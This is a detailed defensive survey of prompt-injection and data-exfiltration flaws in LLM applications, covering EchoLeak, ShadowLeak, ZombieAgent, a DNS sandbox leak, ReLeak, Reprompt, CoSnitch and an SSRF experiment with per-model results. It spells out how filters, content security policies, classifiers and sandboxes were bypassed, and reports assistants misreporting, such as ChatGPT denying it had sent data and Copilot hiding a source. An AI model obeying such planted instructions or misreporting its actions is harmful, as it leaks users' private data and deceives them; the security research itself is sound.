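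Filtering generated code has a poor record. LlamaIndex, another popular framework, evaluated model-written Python with a supposedly safe function that relied mostly on detecting forbidden characters. *New, old and new-old web vulnerabilities in the Era of LLMs* (Nastaj, 2024) describes a bug report in which a prompt told the model it was now a Python programmer and got a system command through the filter.

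The code can also be inside structured data. One component of Langroid, a framework for building agents, asked the model for a structured plan for searching documents. One field of the plan held a calculation, which Langroid passed to a data-analysis library that evaluates expressions. Ma and colleagues report that an attacker who got the model to write a malicious expression in that field might run any command on the computer. Checking that the plan had the right fields would not have stopped this attack, because the expression was in a legitimate field.

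If the feature doesn't need general-purpose code, the safest fix is to replace the evaluator with one that supports only the necessary operations, such as addition and averages. If it does need such code, Nastaj recommends running it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the server. The sandbox should hold no passwords and have no unnecessary network access, since code that runs there can use anything available to it.

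Template engines, which web applications use to fill page layouts with names, dates and other values, have a similar problem. Many of them evaluate small expressions inside the layout. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian discuss a documented case in which an application passed the model's response to the Jinja2 engine as the layout itself. An attacker could make the model write an expression that started from an empty string and followed Python's built-in links between objects until it reached one that could run system commands. React2Shell used the same principle to reach Function. The simple fix here is for the programmer to write the layout and for the application to pass the response as a value, which the engine inserts without evaluating.

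Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also describe, but did not test, an attack on applications in which a model writes XML, a text format that many older business systems use. An XML document can define an abbreviation whose full text comes from a file on the server. If an attacker gets the model to include such a definition, and the receiving program expands the abbreviation, the file's contents end up in the document. Few applications need this feature, and turning it off in the XML parser prevents the attack.

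### Shell commands and the aws-mcp-server flaw

A shell is a program that interprets typed commands. Some characters have special meanings in a shell. A semicolon, for example, ends one command so that another can begin. Text that an application passes to a shell can therefore do more than the application's developer intended. In a case that Nastaj describes, a user asked AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, to repeat a sentence and not to run any commands. The sentence contained the shell's notation for running a command and inserting its output, and the command ran outside the agent's sandbox.

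Attackers can reach a shell indirectly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. An MCP server provides the tools, and an application such as a code editor calls them based on the model's output. One such server, aws-mcp-server, lets a model use the command-line program for Amazon's cloud services. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) reports that the server checked whether a command began with "aws" and did not use certain critical services, then passed the whole line to a shell. An attacker could therefore add a semicolon and any second command.

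MCP servers often run on a developer's own computer and accept no outside connections. Snyk demonstrated a way around this using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. The researchers placed an encoded instruction in a comment in a code repository, directing the model to add an extra command to every later call to the Amazon tool and not to mention it. The model decoded the comment when the developer referred the assistant to the file containing it. Downloading the repository was not enough to trigger the attack.

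The developer then asked for a list of storage folders. Cursor requested approval for a command that started as the developer would expect, and approving it also ran the extra command. Snyk's extra command was harmless and printed the user's name, but an attacker could have stolen the login keys stored on the computer.

The developers had acknowledged in the project's documentation, as reproduced in MagicSlides' *AWS Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, that using a shell carries a risk of command injection. They accepted the risk because they assumed that the person using the assistant was the same trusted person who had set up the server. That was true in Snyk's demonstration, but part of the command came from a stranger's file.

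The documentation also describes the Amazon account's permissions as the main limit on the damage. Those permissions restrict what a command can do in Amazon's cloud, but they don't affect a second command that runs on the developer's own computer.

The project's source code, as shown on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, has the appropriate fix. The server splits the command into separate arguments and starts Amazon's program directly, without a shell, so a semicolon is just another character in an argument. The model could still write a valid Amazon command that does something harmful, such as deleting a folder it should have listed, but the account's permissions do help in that case.

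Snyk reported the flaw on 8 April 2025. The maintainer partly fixed it two days later and fixed the rest after Snyk pointed out the remaining vulnerable code. GCVE's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025) gives it a severity of 9.6 out of 10, and an assessment from the US agency CISA, dated 28 May, lists no exploitation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5059* (2026) describes another command injection in aws-mcp-server, in the code that handles the list of allowed commands. An attacker could exploit it without logging in.

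### Saved data that becomes a trusted object

LLM applications often save conversations and intermediate results and load them again later. LangChain has its own format for this, which stores each LangChain object as a set of named fields, including a reserved field called "lc". When LangChain loads data containing that field, it rebuilds an object instead of returning plain data.

Until December 2025, nothing prevented ordinary data from containing the same field. GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), a copy of the official advisory, locates the main fault in the functions that save data, which failed to mark such a field as ordinary content. The functions that load data then mistook it for LangChain's own marker. Loading was safe only if the saving functions had distinguished ordinary fields from LangChain's markers, so their omission caused damage when the data was loaded.

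The attacker doesn't need direct access to the saved data. According to Positive Technologies' *Langchain · Langchain · CVE-2025-68664*, an attacker can use prompt injection to exploit the flaw through the model's response. The model includes the reserved field in a structured part of its response, the application saves the response, and LangChain later rebuilds it as a trusted object. This could reveal the server's environment variables, where developers commonly keep passwords and API keys, and might allow the attacker to run code.

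OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the first fixed versions. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-68664* explains that LangChain now wraps ordinary data containing the reserved field in an extra layer when saving it and removes the layer when loading it. Only objects that LangChain produced keep the marker. An application that only needs to store text can avoid the problem by using plain JSON and never using the framework to rebuild objects from it.

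### TicketOracle and requests to internal services

The most detailed experiment on these sinks concerns server-side request forgery. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian gave the assistant in TicketOracle, their concert site, a single tool. The tool runs on the site's server, fetches a web address supplied by the model, and returns the contents. The same server runs an administrative service that can list and delete users. This service accepts connections only from the server itself, so outsiders can't reach it directly, but the assistant's tool can.

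The experiment included four direct attacks, in which the attacker used the chat. In the first, the attacker asked the assistant to contact numbered ports on the server to find out which programs were running. In the second, the attacker requested private user records. In the third, the attacker had the assistant call an address that deleted a user and then confirm the deletion. The fourth was "blind", meaning that the address performed an action but returned nothing, so the researchers checked the server's log to see whether the request had arrived. The indirect attack used a planted concert review.

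The researchers ran each attack ten times on each of seven models. They also tested a version of the site whose prompt listed the permitted addresses and concert names and told the model to refuse anything else. This allow-list stopped every direct attack. The table shows how many of the ten attempts succeeded for the direct attacks without the allow-list and for the indirect attack with and without it.

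| Model | Ports | User records | Deletion | Blind | Indirect, no allow-list | Indirect, allow-list in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
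| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was equally vulnerable in every row, but a developer who tested it only with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 might have concluded that it was safe. Switching to a cheaper model later would have exposed the flaw. A model's response to one attack also didn't reliably predict its response to another. Qwen and DeepSeek carried out nearly every direct request but never followed the planted review, while GPT-oss refused to reveal user records to an attacker in the chat but followed the review half the time.

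On Llama, the allow-list stopped every direct attack, but the indirect attack went from six successes to ten. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the stricter prompt amplified the attack on this model, which may be too strong a conclusion given these numbers.

The two tests used different planted reviews. For the stricter version, the researchers added a false announcement that the administrative address was now on the allow-list, so the increase from six to ten could reflect a better attack rather than a harmful defence. Even with identical reviews and independent trials, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time.

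The ten successes show that the allow-list failed to protect Llama. The list was only text in the prompt, and the false announcement of an update to it was text in the same prompt. No code checked that the address was on the list before the tool fetched it.

Several other limits affect the whole table. The ten trials ran one after another in a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers, and ten successes may be little more than one success repeated. Claude's refusals became shorter as the trials went on, which suggests that the history influenced its answers. Except in the blind attack, a trial counted as a success only if the assistant also repeated the result to the user, so the server may have made requests in some of the cases recorded as zero. The researchers used the models available through one provider in April 2026 and did not tailor their prompts to the models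 that refused, so a more determined attacker might have done better.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about written rules in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. They added security guidance to the descriptions that tell a model what each tool does, and had the model review its tool calls before making them. On a set of 792 malicious prompts, 0.13% of attacks succeeded. They argue that this takes less work than repairing each tool's code, and that maintainers are often slow to make repairs. However, their threat model concentrates on hostile text in the user's input, and TicketOracle's written rules also worked well when the attacker was the user. Better descriptions seem worthwhile until a tool is repaired, but an attacker can still reach the vulnerable code if the model makes a mistake.

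TicketOracle's assistant could have supplied a concert name instead of a web address, and the application could have checked the name and built the address itself. No review could then have directed the tool to the administrative service. That service should also have required a login instead of accepting any request from its own machine. It could also have prevented the deletions by refusing to delete anything in response to GET requests, which are meant for reading pages and are the only kind the tool can send.

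Some tools, such as those that summarise any page a user chooses, have to accept arbitrary addresses. Nastaj considers an allow-list impractical for them and recommends permitting only ordinary web protocols and blocking internal addresses. Snyk found that markdownify-mcp, which converts web pages to a simpler text format, would fetch any address. A repair in May 2025 added both checks, but Shi and colleagues report that it later proved insufficient because the checking code had inherited known bypasses from another project. A public address can also redirect to an internal one, so the application has to check each address before contacting it, including the targets of redirects.

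Network rules provide a second barrier that doesn't depend on the application reading the address correctly. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking all outgoing connections except those to approved destinations. In TicketOracle's case, the rule would have to run on the server itself, because a request from a machine to itself never passes through an external firewall. The rule also couldn't block every private network address, because the assistant legitimately fetches concert data from one.

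## Model output that runs scripts or leaks data when it is displayed or fetched

An assistant with no tools can still do harm through the browser that displays its answers. The browser can run scripts and contact other computers, so it is a sink, like a database or a shell.

### How a page displays model text

Models usually format their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which asterisks mark bold text and brackets mark links. The application converts the Markdown into HTML, the markup that browsers display. Links become clickable text, and images become instructions to fetch a picture from a given address. The browser normally fetches the picture as soon as the image appears in the page, without asking the user.

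That fetch sends the image's address to the server hosting it, and servers commonly log the addresses requested. An attacker who can influence the model's answer can make it include an image whose address starts with the attacker's server and ends with something private, such as the subject of an email. When the browser requests the image, the attacker's server logs the subject, even if there is no image at that address.

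This is an exfiltration channel, a route for stolen data to get from the application to an attacker. Ordinary links can also leak data before anyone clicks them. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that chat apps such as Slack and Telegram automatically fetch previews of the links in a message, including links in an assistant's replies.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the image leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft responded in May with a content security policy for Bing Chat, its chatbot at the time. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says that OpenAI showed little interest until December, when it added a URL check to ChatGPT. Rehberger later found ways around the check and discovered that the macOS and iOS apps didn't have it.

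Model output can also cause cross-site scripting if the page displays it without encoding it (for instance, by replacing angle brackets with codes that the browser shows as characters). Developers who always encode visitors' comments may forget to encode their own model's answers.

Rehberger found this flaw in DeepSeek's chat page in November 2024. A script in the model's answer ran in the page, where it could read the token that kept the user logged in. An attacker could therefore hide instructions in a text, wait for someone to ask DeepSeek about it, and take over that person's account. DeepSeek fixed the flaw after Rehberger reported it. Encoding the answer would have stopped the attack, and keeping the token where scripts can't read it would have limited the damage.

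Output also has to be encoded before the browser displays it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, wrapped its answers in a tag that makes the browser show them as plain text. But it added the tag only after the model had finished writing, and until then the page displayed the answer as raw HTML. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the security company Varonis exploited this delay with a prompt that arrived in a link. According to SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, the model wrote an image tag, and the browser requested the image before the protective tag arrived. Encoding each piece of the answer before it reached the page would have prevented this. Microsoft patched the flaw before Varonis published it in June 2026.

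### EchoLeak

Copilot answers an employee's questions using that person's emails, files and chat history. Outsiders can't use it, but they can add to what it reads by emailing the employee. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make Copilot send an employee's data to an outside server, an attack they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, calls it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The victim didn't have to open the email or click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question.

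The question also had to make Copilot retrieve the email. Retrieval systems of this kind usually look for passages close in meaning to the question, so an email about one subject would rarely come up. The researchers wrote a long email with sections on common office subjects, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions in each. Ravia (2025) reports in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

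A classifier checked the email's text for prompt injection before the text reached the model. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as though they were for the employee and never mentioning Copilot, assistants or AI. The classifier could work only if hostile instructions looked different from ordinary office requests, but a sentence asking a colleague to gather some information and put it in a link looks the same whether or not it is an attack.

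The instructions told the reader to add the most sensitive information available to a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and considers it the central fault, because text from outside the organisation directed the model to use data from inside it. Copilot acted as a confused deputy. No control checked whether text from a stranger's email should be able to influence what Copilot did with internal files.

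A filter then removed links to outside addresses from Copilot's answer. It recognised the usual Markdown form, in which the address comes immediately after the link's text, but missed the reference form, in which a label follows the text and the address appears on a separate line next to the same label. The page converted that form into a working link. As with the firewalls that parse web forms differently from the applications behind them, the filter was reliable only if it identified links the same way the page did. The filter could have used the page's own Markdown converter and checked every address in the result.

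At this point the attack still required a click. The researchers removed that step by using an image in reference form, which the filter also missed. The browser requested the image automatically, but Copilot's content security policy blocked the request because the attacker's server wasn't on its list of permitted image sources.

The policy checked which site the browser would contact, which prevented leaks only if no permitted site would forward a request to another site. The list of permitted sites had about 30 entries, several of which covered every address under a Microsoft domain. The researchers first found a SharePoint service that would fetch any address it was given, but the victim would have needed to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Microsoft Teams preview service did the same without an invitation. The policy allowed the browser to request the image from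 Teams, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the secret. Restricting the Teams service to approved destinations, or leaving it off the list, would have stopped this step.

Copilot normally names the sources it used, which could have alerted the employee. But the email included a request that its reader not refer to it "for compliance reasons", and Copilot left it out of the sources it named. This safeguard relied on the model to name its sources, even though a source could influence what the model wrote. Software that listed the retrieved documents independently of the model would still have shown the email.

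According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs in the spring, deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim made the research public. Customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

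Nobody has found evidence that attackers used EchoLeak, and Microsoft told Aim that no customers were affected. The subtitle of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The target was a real, widely used service, but the exploit was a laboratory demonstration with no known victims.

### Permitted sites that pass data on

Like EchoLeak, which used Teams, several exfiltration attacks in the programmer Simon Willison's running log (Willison, 2026) involve a trusted site that an attacker could also use. Researchers found all of these attacks, and none is known to have been used to steal data.

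Superhuman, an email application, allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms is on the same domain and accepts answers in a web address, so a hostile email could make Superhuman's assistant submit the contents of other emails to an attacker's form. Salesforce's policy still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered it and received details of sales leads from Salesforce's assistant.

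By default, Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, could send data only to a short list of domains, including the one for Anthropic's API. Researchers at PromptArmor put their own API key in the planted instructions, and the agent uploaded the user's files to their account. The restriction didn't prevent this because it checked only the destination's domain, and not whose account would receive the data.

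These lists are also hard to maintain. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger reports that Copilot's policy varied between the Microsoft sites that displayed its output and was often too permissive. It allowed a Microsoft hosting domain where many subdomains belonged to customers.

An application can also leak data through an action that seems private, such as emailing users their own data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval, and the message could include images from outside sites. Opening the message sent the images' addresses to those sites. According to Willison, the addresses could include download links for the user's files that worked without a login. Asking for approval before each email, or not loading outside images in those messages, would have prevented the leak.

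### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Content security policies apply only to browsers. When an assistant opens a web page itself, the request comes from the provider's servers and doesn't pass through the user's browser or the employer's network monitoring.

*ShadowLeak*, by the network security company Radware, demonstrated such a leak in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads sources and writes a report. The researchers connected it to a Gmail account and sent that account an email with instructions in invisible text. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent read the instructions, found an employee's name and address in another message, and opened a URL containing both.

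Early versions of the attack failed because the agent recognised direct requests to send personal data as malicious, and searched online for the attacker's address instead of opening it. Naming the browsing tool in the instructions helped, as did blaming failures on the network and telling the agent to keep trying. But the agent still wouldn't put readable personal data in an address. The researchers then told it to convert the data to Base64, a common encoding that anyone can reverse, and described this as a security measure. This version succeeded every time in repeated tests.

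According to Radware, the model encoded the data before the request reached the software that carried it out, so the software received only a meaningless string. If so, that check worked only on readable data. Radware also found no effective limit on which sites the agent could contact. It reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

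OpenAI also prohibited ChatGPT from altering addresses, so it could open them only as they appeared in a source. This stopped the model from writing a secret into an address, but an attacker can still learn something from which of several unaltered addresses the model opens.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* exploited this. The attacker sent an email containing a prepared link for every letter and digit, with instructions for ChatGPT to spell out the secret by opening the matching links in order. To send "doe", ChatGPT opened the links for d, o and e, and the attacker read the word from the server's log. Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

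Radware also made the leak persistent. OpenAI didn't let ChatGPT use its memory after it had used a connected account in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and then a connected account. A shared file could therefore plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to read the attacker's email before answering any message. In another demonstration, ChatGPT leaked addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same email to them.

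### How many requests a secret needs

Suppose the secret is a 20-character code of lowercase letters and digits. If the model can write its own addresses, it can leak the code in one request. If it has to use links supplied by the attacker, one for each possible character, the attacker needs 26 + 10 = 36 links and the model has to make 20 requests.

However, requests can arrive out of order, and caching software may not request the same link twice. Radware solved this by preparing a separate link for each character in each position, with the position included in the link's name. A block of b characters takes 26b + 10b = 36b links, so a 20-character code needs 720 links but still only 20 requests.

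An attacker can also use more links so that the model makes fewer requests. There are 36 × 36 = 1,296 possible pairs of characters, so with one link per pair, the model makes only ten requests.

| Method | Links prepared | Requests for 20 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the secret into an address | None | 1 |
| One link per character | 36 | 20 |
| One link per character and position | 720 | 20 |
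| One link per pair of characters | 1,296 | 10 |

A program can produce any of these lists instantly. An email containing one of the longer lists would be conspicuous, although the attacker can hide the text.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter rule. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites partly because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

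The rule blocks any address the model has just composed and any new list of links the crawler hasn't found. Rehberger points out that it doesn't block links to existing pages, and anyone with a reasonably large website probably already has 36 pages in the index. Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or giving it a stored copy the second time.

That would garble any secret with repeated characters if the attacker had only 36 pages. It wouldn't affect an attacker with 720 indexed pages, because the position-by-position method never uses a page twice. A limit on total visits to one site would be harder to get around. With a limit of five, the attacker would get five characters from the 36-page site, or ten from a site with a page for every pair of characters. Even a few characters can matter if the secret is a short login code or the answer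 to a yes-or-no question.

Anthropic's page-fetching tool had a related weakness. It let Claude open only addresses that the user had entered, that came from a search, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had built a website that told AI assistants to find their user's profile by following links letter by letter. Each page offered links for the next letter, so the site received the letters in order. Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic told Paul it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

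### The DNS route out of ChatGPT's code sandbox

ChatGPT can also run Python code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The code runs in a sandbox that OpenAI designed to have no internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that the sandbox blocked ordinary connections but still answered DNS queries.

DNS, the domain name system, converts names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. To look up a name, a computer sends a query to a resolver, which passes it on until it reaches a server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run that server. If code in the sandbox looks up a name made of a piece of stolen text followed by the attacker's domain, the resolver carries the text to the attacker's server, even though the sandbox never connects to that server directly.

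Each part of a domain name can hold up to 63 characters, so a 20-character secret fits in a single lookup. The replies could also carry data back to the sandbox, and the researchers used this two-way channel to send commands and read the results.

The attack began when a user pasted a malicious prompt into ChatGPT, perhaps one advertised online as a productivity trick, or opened a custom version of ChatGPT with malicious instructions built in. In one demonstration, a custom "personal doctor" sent a patient's name and the chatbot's medical assessment to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not.

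ChatGPT normally asks for permission before a custom version sends data to an outside service. According to Check Point, it gave no warning here because it treated the sandbox as unable to send data out. The isolation failed because DNS queries can carry messages, and attackers have used them that way for many years. A sandbox with no DNS, or one that looks up only approved names, would have prevented this leak.

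OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence of malicious use.

### ReLeak

After Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, the team behind EchoLeak examined Copilot again, this time using AI agents to write and test malicious prompts. On 3 December 2026 they published three more ways, collectively called ReLeak, for a single email to extract an employee's data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of them.

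One attack (CVE-2026-124115) closely resembled EchoLeak. Copilot put confidential information in an image's URL, the browser loaded the image through Bing, and Bing requested the attacker's URL. Varonis had also used Bing as a relay in SearchLeak. Cato's team reported its findings after Microsoft patched SearchLeak, so that patch evidently hadn't stopped every use of Bing for this purpose.

Another vulnerability (CVE-2026-124132) leaked data through Microsoft's background software instead of the browser. Copilot created a document containing an address that included the stolen data, and saved the document to the company's online storage. The background software then processed the file and fetched the address. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that this could happen after the chat had ended. The researchers reproduced it with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The background software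 needed to check addresses in files Copilot wrote as strictly as the chat page checked addresses in Copilot's answers.

The remaining attack (CVE-2026-78501) used Copilot's sandbox for running code. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but the researchers found ways around the block and used Python code to send the data directly to their server. Microsoft rated this flaw 8.6 out of 10.

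The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft patched the sandbox on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. Cato isn't aware of any affected customers.

Cato's researchers complain that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has an interest in saying this because it sells security products, but the Bing attack supports the complaint. The document attack also suggests that every feature that fetches addresses gives attackers another way to send out stolen data, even if its developers never considered it part of the assistant.

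### What the fixes cost users

Users lose little when an application encodes the model's output, because the application can still allow bold text, lists and tables by converting only the Markdown it supports and encoding everything else. Encoding prevents scripts from running and should be standard. It doesn't prevent leaks through images, because an image with a stolen secret in its address is valid Markdown.

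Blocking remote images closes the channel EchoLeak used. Users lose pictures from the web, which matters more in a shopping assistant than in one that summarises contracts. The application can still show images it stores, as long as the application chooses them and the model doesn't write their addresses. Links remain a risk because people click on them, and chat apps may fetch them to make previews. Showing the full destination before a link opens would help attentive users, though a secret encoded in Base64 looks much like the codes in ordinary web addresses.

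A strict content security policy lets an application display remote images from permitted sites, while images from every other site appear broken. The permitted sites should only serve files, not forward requests, accept form submissions or let customers publish their own pages. The company also has to check regularly that it still controls each domain. Copilot's list of permitted sites would have been difficult to reduce to this standard, because many of Microsoft's own services fetch or store things for their users.

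Only server-side control of outgoing requests could have stopped ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and the sandbox leaks. The simplest version for a sandbox is to block all network access, including DNS, but then users can't have the code download data or install additional software. For a browsing agent, OpenAI's check against public addresses allows most ordinary reading but interrupts people who want the agent to open a new or private page. OpenAI also detects when information from a conversation is about to reach a third party, and either shows the user what would be sent or blocks it. OpenAI warns that frequent alerts can train people to click through them without thinking.

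Willison argues that these attacks require access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these stops the theft, and Willison considers the last generally the easiest to remove. That is good advice for a support chatbot, which rarely needs to contact outside sites, but it's much harder to follow for an agent like Deep Research, whose purpose is to open web pages. Its developers could instead stop it from browsing once it has read a user's email, but then it couldn't combine email and web research in one report, which is why a user would connect the account.

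Reddy and Gujral suggest separating the sources earlier, by keeping email from outside senders apart from internal documents in Copilot's prompt. They report that Microsoft's patches added options to exclude outside messages in some situations. If enforced in code, such a rule would have stopped EchoLeak regardless of what the filters missed. However, Copilot may then overlook relevant information, such as a customer's reply about a project. They also suggest labelling the outside text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. This keeps the information available but works only if the model complies.

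A company has to apply its chosen controls everywhere its software displays model output or fetches an address. Rehberger still worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the company's new check.

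## Links and web pages that reach the assistant through the user's session

An attacker can reach the assistant through the user's browser, which is already logged in to it. If the user clicks the attacker's link or visits the attacker's web page, the browser can immediately submit a prompt or change a setting. This route is more direct than a hostile email, which can influence the assistant only if the assistant reads it.

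These attacks are related to cross-site request forgery (CSRF). In classic CSRF, the same-origin policy prevents the hostile page from reading the response to its forged request, so the attacker might change the victim's email address but couldn't read the victim's mail. An assistant can remove this limit, because the attacker can include a prompt in the forged request that instructs the assistant to find private data and send it out.

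### Prompts that arrive in a link

Many assistants accept a prompt in their web address. The link ends with a parameter, usually called q, whose value the page copies into the text box. This lets another website or a browser shortcut open a chat with a question already typed.

The consumer version of Microsoft Copilot also ran the question as soon as the page loaded. Varonis' *Reprompt*, published in January 2026, explains how anyone who clicked an attacker's link submitted the attacker's prompt under their own login. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so checking the domain wouldn't have helped.

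Copilot had two safeguards against leaking data. It usually refused to open a web address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive information from the address before opening it. Researchers at Varonis supplied a reason by presenting the task as a puzzle about identifying a bird. They also told Copilot to make every function call twice and compare the results. In their test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the first request but sent it intact in the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft checked only the first request for speed. A check in the code that sends the requests would have applied to all of them.

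The prompt also told Copilot to follow any instructions it received in reply, so the attacker's server could request one piece of information at a time, starting with the user's local time and location and ending with a summary of the last conversation. Someone who inspected the original link couldn't tell what the attacker would ask for later. The exchange continued even after the user closed the tab.

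Copilot's web application didn't confirm that the user wanted to send the prompt. The usual defences against CSRF don't work well here. Browsers can withhold cookies from requests that other sites trigger, but under the common SameSite=Lax setting, they still send cookies when a user follows a link. Copilot also couldn't require a secret value known only to its own pages, because the feature is meant to let links elsewhere start a chat. It could instead have filled in the text box and waited for the user to press Enter.

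Microsoft fixed the flaw, which didn't affect its enterprise product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. But SearchLeak used a similar link against that product. Phishing filters were unlikely to flag the link because it was on a legitimate microsoft.com domain, according to The Next Web.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another such flaw in the consumer Copilot. By this account, the q parameter only filled in the text box, but adding an undocumented parameter made the prompt run automatically. The researchers found that parameter by asking Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt by itself and questioning each reason it gave. Copilot eventually named the parameter while explaining how Microsoft had disabled it, but the parameter still worked when the researchers tried it.

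Copilot could also read the user's Gmail, Google Drive and calendar if the user had connected them. These connections relied on the user having started each request, but nothing checked this when the prompt came from a link. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. Gmail and its permission system worked correctly, since the user had allowed Copilot to read the mail.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives its identifier as CVE-2026-24301 and its severity as 8.8 out of 10. Varonis found no evidence of real attacks. TechRadar speculates that Microsoft fixed the flaw by telling Copilot not to explain its defences, but that alone would have left the parameter working for anyone who already knew about it.

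### What the user sees before pressing Enter

Anthropic's website Claude.ai let links fill in its text box but waited for the user to press Enter before sending the prompt. Luz (2026), in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, a report from the company Oasis Security, showed that users could still send instructions they couldn't see, because the text box didn't display HTML tags but the page sent them to the model. A link could fill the box with "summarize the news" and hide further instructions inside a tag. In a harmless example, the hidden text asked for ten jokes about horses.

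The text box and the model interpreted the same text differently, as the two servers do in request smuggling, and the user approved only what the box displayed. Removing the tags, or displaying them as ordinary characters, would have prevented this. The hidden text appeared in the conversation after the user sent it, but Claude might already have acted on it by then.

Even without any connected accounts, Claude could search the user's earlier conversations. Sending them to an attacker was harder, because the tool for opening web pages wasn't available for the first message and Claude's code sandbox could contact only a few sites. Luz therefore used PromptArmor's method from Claude Cowork, giving Claude the attacker's API key and having it upload a past conversation to the attacker's Anthropic account.

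Luz first tried sending the conversation as a prompt through the attacker's account, but account holders can't read such prompts afterwards. Uploading it to Anthropic's file storage worked better because the attacker, though unable to download the file directly, could ask Claude to show its contents in a new conversation. To get Claude to cooperate, Luz described the upload as a programming example and the key as a dummy that should fail.

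Luz also found a way to make the link look trustworthy. The claude.com site had an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to any address included in the link. Google requires the domain displayed in an ad to match the domain of its link. An attacker could therefore buy an ad that displayed claude.com and sent visitors through the redirect to the prepared prompt on Claude.ai. Google's advertising tools can also target a list of specific email addresses. Luz illustrates this step with ad previews and doesn't report any victims.

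The standard fix for an open redirect is an allow-list of destinations. A list of Anthropic's own domains wouldn't have been enough here, because the redirect ended at Claude.ai. The list would have had to specify individual pages, or the redirect would have had to remove any prompt from the address.

Anthropic had fixed the hidden text by the time Oasis published the report on 18 March 2026, and later closed the redirect route too. But Oasis Security's *PromptFiction*, a follow-up published in July, found that a link beginning with claude:// opened Claude's desktop application and submitted a prompt without waiting for the user to press Enter. The application displayed only the opening lines of a long message, so an attacker could begin with a request for ASCII art and put the harmful instructions further down.

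The follow-up also demonstrated an attack on users who had installed Anthropic's Filesystem Server, an MCP server that lets Claude read and write files. The hidden instructions told Claude to add a "remote debugging" connection to every program it wrote later in the session. When the user asked for a script, Claude added the connection to it. The application might ask for permission to save the file, but the user would naturally agree, having just requested the script. Running the script let the attacker execute code on the user's computer.

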